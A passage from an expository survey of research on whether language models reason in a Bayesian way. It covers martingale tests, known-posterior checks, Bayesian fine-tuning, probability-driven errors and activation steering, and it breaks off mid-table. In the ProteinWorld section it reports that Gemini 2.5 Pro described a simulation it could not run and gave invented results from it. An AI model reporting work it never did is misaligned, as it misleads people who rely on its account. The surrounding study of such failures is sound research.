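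The coefficient does not measure whether the updates are the right size, so a model that always changed its log-odds by half the correct amount would still score a perfect 1. Every model changed its log-odds too little on average. For the smallest and largest models of each family, an expected change of 1 in log-odds went with an actual change of only 0.30 to 0.48. Imran and colleagues did not establish why, though they suspect that the evidence sentences were too improbable as text. They tested only models without further training to follow instructions, and none larger than about 15 billion weights, so the trend is a poor guide to the much larger commercial models of 2026.

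*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that does depend on the size of the update. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method elicits a model's priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplies them, and measures the KL divergence between the result and the model's stated posterior.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to models playing games. The models' updates became less Bayesian as the games went on. In the early rounds, beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs it stated, so testing only stated probabilities may underestimate the information a network has.

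### The martingale property

A model's forecasts can also conflict with its own later forecasts, which violates the martingale property, one of the conditions under which predictive Monte Carlo works. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss and then generates that toss itself. If its forecast becomes 0.62 after a head and 0.50 after a tail, its average forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.572, although the generated toss contains no new information about the coin. A forecast of 0.57 after a tail would have kept the average at 0.6 and satisfied the property.

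Falck and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial to explain why a model's probabilities should be consistent with each other. The trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to generate the missing results many times and uses them to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates results, the decision depends partly on that drift, which doesn't come from any patient's data.

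They tested six models from 2020 to 2023: two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The prompts contained coin tosses, normally distributed numbers, or short statements about patients' symptoms and illness. The researchers had the models continue the data many times and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model, using three checks:

- The average generated value should stay the same along the continuation.
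- A generated value should be related to the next value in the same way as to later ones.
- Estimates from different continuations should agree more closely as the prompt contains more data, with their spread shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

When the models generated 25 tosses after seeing 50, most passed the first two checks, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 generated tosses. On the normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the medical statements. On the third check, the spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

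The researchers gave little weight to failures over long continuations, because the chance of a lapse grows with length. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each step has about a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. They also acknowledged that their small artificial datasets differ from the ordinary uses of language models.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. On average, the probabilities drifted during about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently greatly reduced the drift. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones reduced it further.

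Telling the model to answer repeatedly also changed its answers. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 78% when the model answered directly and 50% when the researchers averaged its repeated answers. With the five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. Some of the early drift may therefore come from the unusual format.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to reasoning in words. A Bayesian's current probability does not predict whether new evidence will raise or lower it. If a model's initial probability predicts the direction of change, its reasoning is reinforcing its first opinion.

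### When order carries information

By the law of total probability, the martingale property holds for any coherent forecaster's probability of one fixed event. Falck and colleagues' version also compares forecasts for different events, such as the 51st and 75th tosses. This assumes that the tosses are interchangeable, so a Bayesian whose prior doesn't treat them that way can fail the test.

In the earlier example of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose there is a 10% chance before each toss that someone swaps the coin for the other kind. The ideal forecast for heads is then 0.37 after heads, heads, tails, tails and 0.63 after tails, tails, heads, heads, because recent tosses are better evidence about the current coin. A forecaster who ruled out swaps would forecast 0.5 in both cases. When swaps are possible, the forecast also depends on how far ahead the toss is. After the first sequence,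 the probability of heads is 0.37 for the next toss and 0.40 for the one after.

Most text resembles the coin that can change. A later sentence may correct an earlier one, lists are often sorted, and conversations change subject, so it is reasonable for a model trained on text to treat order as evidence. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model adjusted its forecasts when the mean of a list of numbers changed partway through. A model may therefore fail the test because it has a sensible prior about text. In the clinical trial, however, the design makes the order of patients irrelevant, and a model that still relies on order after being told so is making a mistake.

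Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact tests but argue that the failures may add little to the loss. They consider all the orders in which the same examples could appear in a prompt. The average extra loss from using one order equals the extra loss of the forecast averaged over all orders, plus a non-negative penalty for order sensitivity.

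For example, suppose the ideal forecast is 0.6 and a model gives 0.5 for one order of the examples and 0.7 for the other. The average of the two forecasts equals the ideal, so its extra loss is zero. The separate forecasts have an average extra loss of 0.031 bits, all of it from order sensitivity. Anyone who uses a single prompt therefore gets a wrong forecast, even though the model is Bayesian on average.

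Averaging over orders reduced log loss by widely varying amounts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples reduced its log loss by only 0.0023 nats. When the model answered questions from retrieved passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced its log loss by 0.104 nats per token, compared with 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chlon and colleagues also compared model forecasts with those of an exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian predictor's, once they had mixed in 1% uniform guessing. This is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because after so many symbols a forecast based on raw frequencies is almost the same as the Bayesian one. Short sequences are more informative. After four symbols, the model's averaged forecasts were closer to the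 Bayesian forecasts than to the raw frequencies by 0.134 bits. But with four possible symbols instead of two, they were still 0.116 bits from the Bayesian forecasts.

Another experiment supports the idea that models use order for good reason. The researchers changed the position information that Qwen2.5-7B received, so that every example seemed to start at the same place. On binary sequences, where order was irrelevant, this cut the variation between orders about 21-fold and slightly increased the loss. In a task where the first example mattered most, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

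### Coherence and accuracy

Bayesian probabilities must be coherent, but coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Such a forecaster would pass any Dutch book or total-probability check.

In practice, coherence and accuracy are often correlated. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between them across their 15 models, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Potash found a similar link within each of the seven models, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with residuals of 0.1 or less.

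Part of that link is automatic, because when two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A large residual can reveal such an error even when the right answer is unknown, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. When residuals were large, the total was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Small residuals don't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by an average of 0.25 in log-odds even where its residuals were at most 0.1, partly because a word like "usually" has no exact numerical value.

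Making a model more coherent can make its confidence less reliable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the five starting answers reduced the drift, but on the common-sense questions they increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.127 to 0.197.

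## Checking a language model's updates against a known posterior

Coherence tests compare a model's probabilities only with each other, so a model can pass them and still be wrong. To test whether a model updates by the right amount, an experimenter can write a problem with a known prior and likelihood, calculate the exact posterior after each piece of evidence, and compare it with the model's answers. Researchers make the same comparison for small networks, where they also control the training data, but with a large language model they control only the prompt, and its answers may depend on assumptions not stated there.

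### Telling a wrong prior from a wrong update

The box holds equal numbers of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, so after heads, heads, tails, the probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8. Suppose models A and B both answer 0.9, which is too high. To find out why, the experimenter also asks each model for the probability of the 0.8 coin before the tosses. Model A gives 0.7 and model B gives 0.5.

The three tosses should multiply the odds on the 0.8 coin by 4, whatever the odds were beforehand. Model A's odds rose from 2.3 to 9.3, a factor of 4, so its update was right but its prior was wrong. Model B started from the right prior, but its odds rose from 1 to 9, so its update was too large. As tosses accumulate, model A's odds stay 2.3 times too high, which hardly affects the probability in the end, while model B adds a new error with every toss.

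A model may also appear to update incorrectly because it assumes a different likelihood from the experimenter's. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of examples, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The outcome's probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompts did not mention this rule. The models' errors shrank when the researchers recalculated the posterior assuming that it mattered which features were present.

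Leaving the prior out of the prompt creates a similar ambiguity. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language. They gave shorter programs a higher prior probability and calculated the exact forecast for each test question. Their prompts said that one fixed program had produced the examples, but did not describe the language or the prior. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 configurations with available probabilities were farther from the exact forecasts than a predictor that assigned equal probability to the three possible symbols. Ozelim and Zenil caution that this gap is not evidence of irrationality, because it reflects both the models' updating and their default assumptions about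 what a program is likely to do.

### Coin tosses and poor priors

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, looked for both kinds of error in open models, using the probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. They measured the prior with 50 prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favoured heads.

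Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to correct this. Models not trained to follow instructions gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always landed the same way. Listing example tosses worked better than stating the bias. Just three tosses brought the forecasts much closer to the true bias, though a gap remained even after 100. Model size made no clear difference between 70 million and 12 billion weights.

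Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 coin tosses in which the coin's bias was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. They then fitted a Bayesian predictor that gives less weight to older tosses. It keeps a count α for heads and β for tails and forecasts heads with probability α/(α + β). At each toss, it multiplies both counts by a factor γ and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Predictors with γ below 1 matched the models' forecasts much better than those with γ = 1, in some cases almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way with a slight discount on old evidence, and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

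"Slight" describes the forgetting in some of these models better than in others. Once the counts settle, each toss moves the forecast a fraction 1 − γ of the way towards the latest result. This fraction was 12% for Llama 3.1 8B (fitted γ = 0.88) and 53% for its instruction-trained version (γ = 0.47). A Bayesian with a uniform prior who assumes a fixed coin would move only about 2% of the way after 50 tosses. Some forgetting was reasonable because the coin did change in this test, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that expects coins to change from one that loses track of old tosses. A long run from a coin that the prompt describes as fixed would help tell them apart.

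### Larger models and overconfidence

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, showing them one coin toss per message and asking them to predict the next result. The coins had biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The reference was the Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses.

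The models' forecasts generally moved in the right direction, and the larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But the small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the reference forecast is only 0.745. Samanta and colleagues therefore say that the agreement Gupta and colleagues found depends heavily on circumstances.

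The wording of the question may have contributed to the overconfidence. The models had to predict the next toss by choosing an answer, and the best guess for a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads is always heads. A model that always gives its best guess will assign heads a probability near 1 even if it has estimated the bias correctly.

A second task separates a model's inferences from its predictions. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of film viewer from real ratings and gave each model 50 ratings by one viewer, with the film titles removed. The model had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The ideal prediction averages the four types' ratings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The table gives the total variation distance from the ideal, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

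| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type but worse at forecasting the rating. The models' forecasts fell short of the ideal predictor's partly because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the ideal predictor had the full spread of ratings. That doesn't explain why the gap in forecasting grew with model size. Telling the models which type they had judged most likely slightly improved some of their forecasts.

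### Invented proteins and 20 Questions

Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether reasoning and tools help. They first checked that a model's stated probabilities could come from a single distribution. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the answers broke the rule when the questions were in separate conversations. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions were in one conversation, violations fell to 10% of cases for Gemini and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. Filbry and colleagues therefore gave the models the hypotheses, prior and evidence in one conversation.

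The first of two test problems is 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can write down the correct likelihood for every animal and question, so the reference posterior uses the model's own probabilities for the answer each candidate animal would give. This tests whether the model combines its own judgments consistently. The second problem, ProteinWorld, has a correct posterior that doesn't depend on the model's judgments, because the prompt states the prior and all the relevant distributions. It has five artificial worlds, each with eight invented classes of protein and six experiments.

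In each run, the model chose experiments, saw the results and gave its posterior after each one. Comparing these posteriors with those of a Bayesian reference that received the same results showed how well the model had updated. A second Bayesian agent chose its own experiments, so its lead over the model measured how much the model's errors hurt its performance.

Without written reasoning, all five models tested moved far from the posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, the Bayesian agent gave the true answer over 30 percentage points more probability than any model. A small case with four proteins of equal prior probability and one measurement, −1.4657, shows the typical error of the stronger models. The likelihood of this value is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. The correct posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354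 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967, but Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds on Xylocorein were 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. The prompt stated the prior, so this looks like an update error.

When the same model could reason in writing first, it gave exactly 0.967. It listed the means and variances, evaluated the bell-curve formula for each protein, applied the prior and divided by the total. On the full ProteinWorld problems with exact formulas, reasoning brought the KL divergence from the posterior close to zero for modern models, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent's performance. In 20 Questions, the same model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes and answers that reached the length limit before the final division. The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens.

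In a harder version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another and experiments are noisy, so the likelihood is an average over all possible attribute values and has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the calculation correctly, including the need for Monte Carlo simulation, in which many attribute values are drawn at random and the likelihood is averaged over them. It had no way to run code, but it described a simulation anyway and reported results from it. The table shows one case, in which the reference posterior also comes from simulation.

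| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Telling the model not to simulate removed the invented results, but it then oversimplified and ruled out two proteins that together had a probability of 0.42. This is a serious error when experiments are run in sequence, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and its small error is consistent with random sampling. Across all the hard problems, running code brought both the KL divergence and the performance gap close to zero.

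Some systems do the updating outside the model and use it only to estimate individual likelihoods. In 20 Questions, three recent reasoning models that handled the whole procedure themselves did about as well as one such system. Filbry and colleagues conclude that restricting the model this way may no longer be necessary, but they still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities to keep them consistent across conversations.

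### Implicit and written-out inference

A model that calculates a posterior in writing needs a different explanation from one whose forecasts match the posterior without a written calculation. A transformer trained on coin sequences takes its prior from the training data, whereas Gemma took its prior for the four proteins from the prompt. Gemma had presumably learned Bayes' rule and the bell-curve formula from its training text. Its match with the exact posterior shows that it can carry out the procedure, but is almost no evidence of what prior it acquired in training.

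Changing the prior stated in the prompt can help distinguish a written calculation from an implicit forecast. A correct written calculation will use the new prior immediately, but an implicit forecast may still reflect training, as it did when Gupta and colleagues' models favoured heads whatever the prompt said about the coin. The types of error can also help distinguish them. In Filbry and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models ranked the hypotheses correctly without reasoning but assigned them the wrong probabilities, whereas with reasoning they made arithmetic mistakes.

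In Marr's terms, the two models solve the same problem at the computational level but use different algorithms. Anderson's third step, computational limits, also applies. Gemma had everything it needed in the prompt both times, but a single pass through a network allows only a fixed amount of calculation. Written reasoning and code raise that limit, so failure without reasoning doesn't show that a model has the wrong account of the problem.

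In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helped models interpret evidence more than it helped them gather it. They gave models and people four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the success lost to poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the success lost to poor button choices by only 3.0. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named had an average posterior probability of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

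Sun and colleagues tested models' beliefs and decisions separately, asking for a probability in one prompt and, in another, for the best action given the penalty for each kind of mistake. With reasoning, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no consequential errors on problems with no features or one. With five features, they did make errors, mostly because their probabilities were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even on the simplest problems. Even when the prompt supplied the probabilities, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

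In at least one test, GPT-4o's next-token probabilities reflected a pattern that its written reasoning missed. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) describes the test, which uses a hidden code that pairs symbols, so that if A maps to B then B maps to A. When this pattern strongly indicated the answer, GPT-4o gave the correct symbol a next-token probability of 98.7%. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it noted that no output could occur twice but missed the pairing and guessed among the remaining symbols. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one prompt format and small samples.

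Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Gemini's account of a simulation it never ran is an extreme example. An analyst can read each step of a written calculation, but should also change a number in the prompt and check that the answer changes as Bayes' rule requires.

### Training a model to imitate an ideal assistant

Researchers can also try to train Bayesian updating into a model's direct answers, instead of giving it more room to calculate. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted.

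The benchmark is a Bayesian assistant that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 sets of preferences. After each choice the user makes, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on whether each set is compatible with that choice. Suppose a user picks a nonstop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750 over two slower flights with stops, priced at $370 and $100. This choice rules out a user who cares only about saving money. The choice does not show whether the user wanted a short flight or a nonstop one, so the assistant keeps both possibilities until a later choice distinguishes them.

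The Bayesian assistant recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best of eight language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds. People who took the assistant's role for some of the users reached 47%. Several models hardly improved after the first round, and neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds meaningfully improved their performance. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, before the reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested.

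Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further in two ways. In "oracle" teaching, the model learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, it learned from the Bayesian assistant, whose early guesses were often wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the last round. The hotel and shopping tasks did not appear in training.

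| Task | Model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
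| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Surprisingly, a model learns better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from the right answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model learns from these guesses to stay uncertain. A related reason comes from the log-loss derivation. With unlimited data, training on users' choices would also lead to the posterior predictive. But each choice is partly unpredictable from the evidence so far, so with limited data the model learns from a noisy signal. The assistant's recommendation depends only on the options and the evidence, which makes it easier to learn.

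The shopping task is the most useful for judging transfer, because it uses real products and nobody can easily write down a Bayesian assistant for it. Bayesian teaching helped all three models there, but its advantage over oracle teaching was only 3 points for Qwen, and models trained directly on shopping did better still.

Qiu and colleagues also collected choices from 500 people. Every assistant did worse with them than with the simulated users, because people did not always choose according to the preferences they had stated. The models that had learned from the Bayesian assistant did better than the assistant itself, which is ideal only for users who behave as its likelihood assumes. Even before they were taught, the models did well with these people after one round, probably because many people want cheap flights and the models' priors reflect that.

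van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, suggest that the models can internalize the principles of Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested this by examining the Gemma models from the flight study. The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time and the oracle-taught one 69%. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it usually preferred the ideal assistant's second choice. Linear probes could recover the probabilities of different preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one.

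Tsvilodub and colleagues then ran a kind of intervention missing from Shai and colleagues' study of belief states. They shifted the model's activity after the fourth round towards its typical activity for a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. The Bayesian-taught model passed this test 77% of the time and the oracle-taught model 52%, where chance is 50%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Changing one layer at one position did nothing, so the edit had to cover eight layers and about 33 tokens.

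To find out where the remaining errors came from, the researchers put the recovered beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's agreement with the ideal only from 84% to 86%, so its errors lay mostly in its beliefs. The oracle-taught model's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests it held information about the user that it did not use.

The results are evidence that Bayesian teaching gave the model beliefs that it acts on without writing anything down, but weaker evidence that it updates those beliefs one round at a time. When the researchers restricted attention so that information had to pass from each round to the next, agreement with the ideal fell from 84% to 56%. When they blocked that route but let the model gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68%. The model seems to rely more on combining the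 rounds in a single step, though neither route alone accounts for its performance.

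## Building a Bayesian model of a language model's behaviour

Bayesian inference can also help explain how language models behave on tasks with a single right answer, such as counting letters or decoding a cipher. The analyst assumes a prior and a likelihood, works out where a Bayesian model with those assumptions would make errors, and compares these predictions with the language model's actual errors.

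### Why a next-word predictor favours probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied rational analysis to language models. They expected the models' training in next-word prediction to influence their behaviour even when people use them for other tasks.

They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is probable as a piece of text. In the derivation, x is the prompt and y is a possible answer.

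1. The model looks for the answer with the highest P(y | x).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). The prior P(y) is the probability of the answer as text, and the likelihood P(x | y) measures how well the prompt fits that answer.
3. If the task is deterministic, only one answer fits the prompt. A perfect predictor gives every other answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior makes no difference.
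4. A real network learns the likelihood imperfectly and leaves some wrong answers with a likelihood above zero. A probable wrong answer can then beat an improbable right one.

Suppose a list has 29 letters and the model counts imprecisely, so the likelihood is 0.6 for 29 and 0.2 for 30. If 30 is four times as common as 29 in text, which is about the real ratio, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 29 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for 30. The model gives 30 a probability of 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and answers wrongly. If the list has 30 letters and the likelihoods are swapped, the weights are 2.4 for 30 and 0.2 for 29, and the model answers correctly with 92% confidence.

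The evidence for 29 must therefore be stronger than 4 to 1 to overcome the prior. Answering 30 would be a sensible guess if lists of 30 letters really were four times as common as lists of 29. It becomes a systematic mistake only because the person asking wants the exact count.

Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities, so the second step assumes nothing about the network. The fourth step contains the substantive claim, that the network has a good estimate of how probable an answer is as text but an uncertain estimate of how the answer relates to the prompt. McCoy and colleagues analyse the network at Marr's computational level, so they do not suggest that it calculates a prior and a likelihood.

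### Testing the prediction on GPT-4

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, most of them deterministic. For several tasks, the right answer was a sentence, and the researchers prepared three versions of each sentence. The most probable was an ordinary sentence from a news site. They made the second by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and the least probable by also shuffling the words. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the most and least probable versions.

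| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the article task, the sentences with improbable answers also had improbable inputs, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two effects. Further experiments suggested that the answers mattered more.

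GPT-4 showed the same effect when counting, including the gap between 29 and 30 letters described in the opening section. Larger numbers are harder to count to and also rarer in text, so the researchers checked which property better predicted GPT-4's accuracy. When it counted letters, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a number's frequency in text and 0.76 with its size.

A network might do badly on improbable answers just because it has had less training on rare text. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the Bayesian account also predicts which wrong answer the models will give. They changed one word in each news sentence, so that "building a bridge of their own" became "building a bridge of their owl", and encoded the result with the 13-place cipher. Both models produced the original sentence more often than they correctly decoded the altered one.

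The account also explains why rare tasks are harder. If a model has seen few examples of a task, its likelihood is nearly flat, so its answer depends mostly on the prior. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences when the cipher shifted letters by one place and 76% for a shift of three, but only 2% for a shift of two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common in internet text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. With a shift of 10, it sometimes ignored the input and produced a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

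These failures don't seem to come from the difficulty of the tasks. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. They mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers into those orders correctly 82% and 80% of the time.

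Some results fit less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the public text collection the researchers used, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13. GPT-4's training text may have had different proportions. When decoding a shift of 2, GPT-4 also inserted words such as "decryption" and "cipher", which are rare in general but related to the instructions. The prior must therefore depend partly on the topic of the prompt, which makes it harder to specify in advance.

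In the published version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and again found that probability influenced the models in the predicted ways. The claim is only that some answers are harder for language models than others. The models may still be able to do all of the tasks, and other ways of prompting can raise accuracy a great deal.

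### Reasoning models

Written reasoning can reduce the prior's influence by adding evidence. In the letter example, suppose a model counts twice, independently, and each count supports 29 over 30 by 3 to 1. Together they support 29 by 9 to 1, which outweighs the prior of 4 to 1 for 30 and gives 29 a probability of 69%. If the list has 30 letters, one count is enough. A model that can reason at length should therefore make fewer errors overall, but need more reasoning when the answer is improbable.

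McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found this pattern in o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than older models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hid the content of the model's reasoning but reported its length. On all four tasks compared, the model tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

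Differences between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first, possibly because o1 scored close to 100% on both. The researchers then made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with i, and o1 was again much better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. The length of o1's reasoning also differed between tasks on which its accuracy was nearly the same. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but the second task took far more reasoning.

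McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect persists. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time and may favour probable text at every step. It may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look. They propose giving models abilities that involve no probabilistic judgment, such as running Python code.

The o1 results are two years old, and much stronger models have replaced o1. When a newer model makes no errors on these tasks, we can no longer use its accuracy to test the account, but we can still use the length of its reasoning.

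More recently, Guiomar and colleagues studied how reasoning affects the use of evidence in the game where players look for the one biased button among four. They measured how much the success rate improved as the number of rounds increased. It rose by 40 percentage points on average with extended reasoning, about 11 with an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, and about 3 without either.

They also built a model of the players' behaviour. It has an internal posterior, which it updates after every press, and a bias towards certain choices that does not depend on the evidence. After fitting it to each language model, they had it play complete games and compared the results with the language model's own. This is a stricter check than fitting single choices, because an error in one simulated round affects the rounds that follow.

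### Examples and steering as changes in belief

We can also write the letter count in log-odds. The evidence for 29 contributes ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and the prior contributes −ln 4 = −1.39. The total is −0.29, so 30 is more probable. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use the same addition to predict how a language model responds to prompts containing many examples of a behaviour and to activation steering, in which a researcher directly changes the network's internal activity.

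Their main experiments concern personas that the model rarely adopts by default, such as one that believes life has no meaning. The model is asked whether it would make a given statement and answers yes or no. The prompt contains N earlier questions, each with the answer that fits the persona, and the researchers record the probability that the model's next answer also fits. The persona would answer yes to half of the questions, so a model cannot succeed by always answering yes.

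The Bayesian model has two hypotheses, that the persona applies and that it does not, and builds the log-odds between them from three terms.

1. The prior log-odds b are negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts.
2. Each example is evidence for the persona. If all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies of language models found slower growth, so the researchers use γN^(1−α), the same discount that Wurgaft and colleagues used in their model of training.
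3. Steering adds a fixed amount, whatever the prompt contains. The researchers subtract the model's average activity on prompts without the persona from its average on prompts with it. They add m times this difference to the activity at one layer. If the network represents the persona as a direction in its activity, this should change the log-odds by a × m.

The result is

log-odds = a × m + b + γN^(1−α)

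and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). With illustrative values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering (m = 0) | Steering (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
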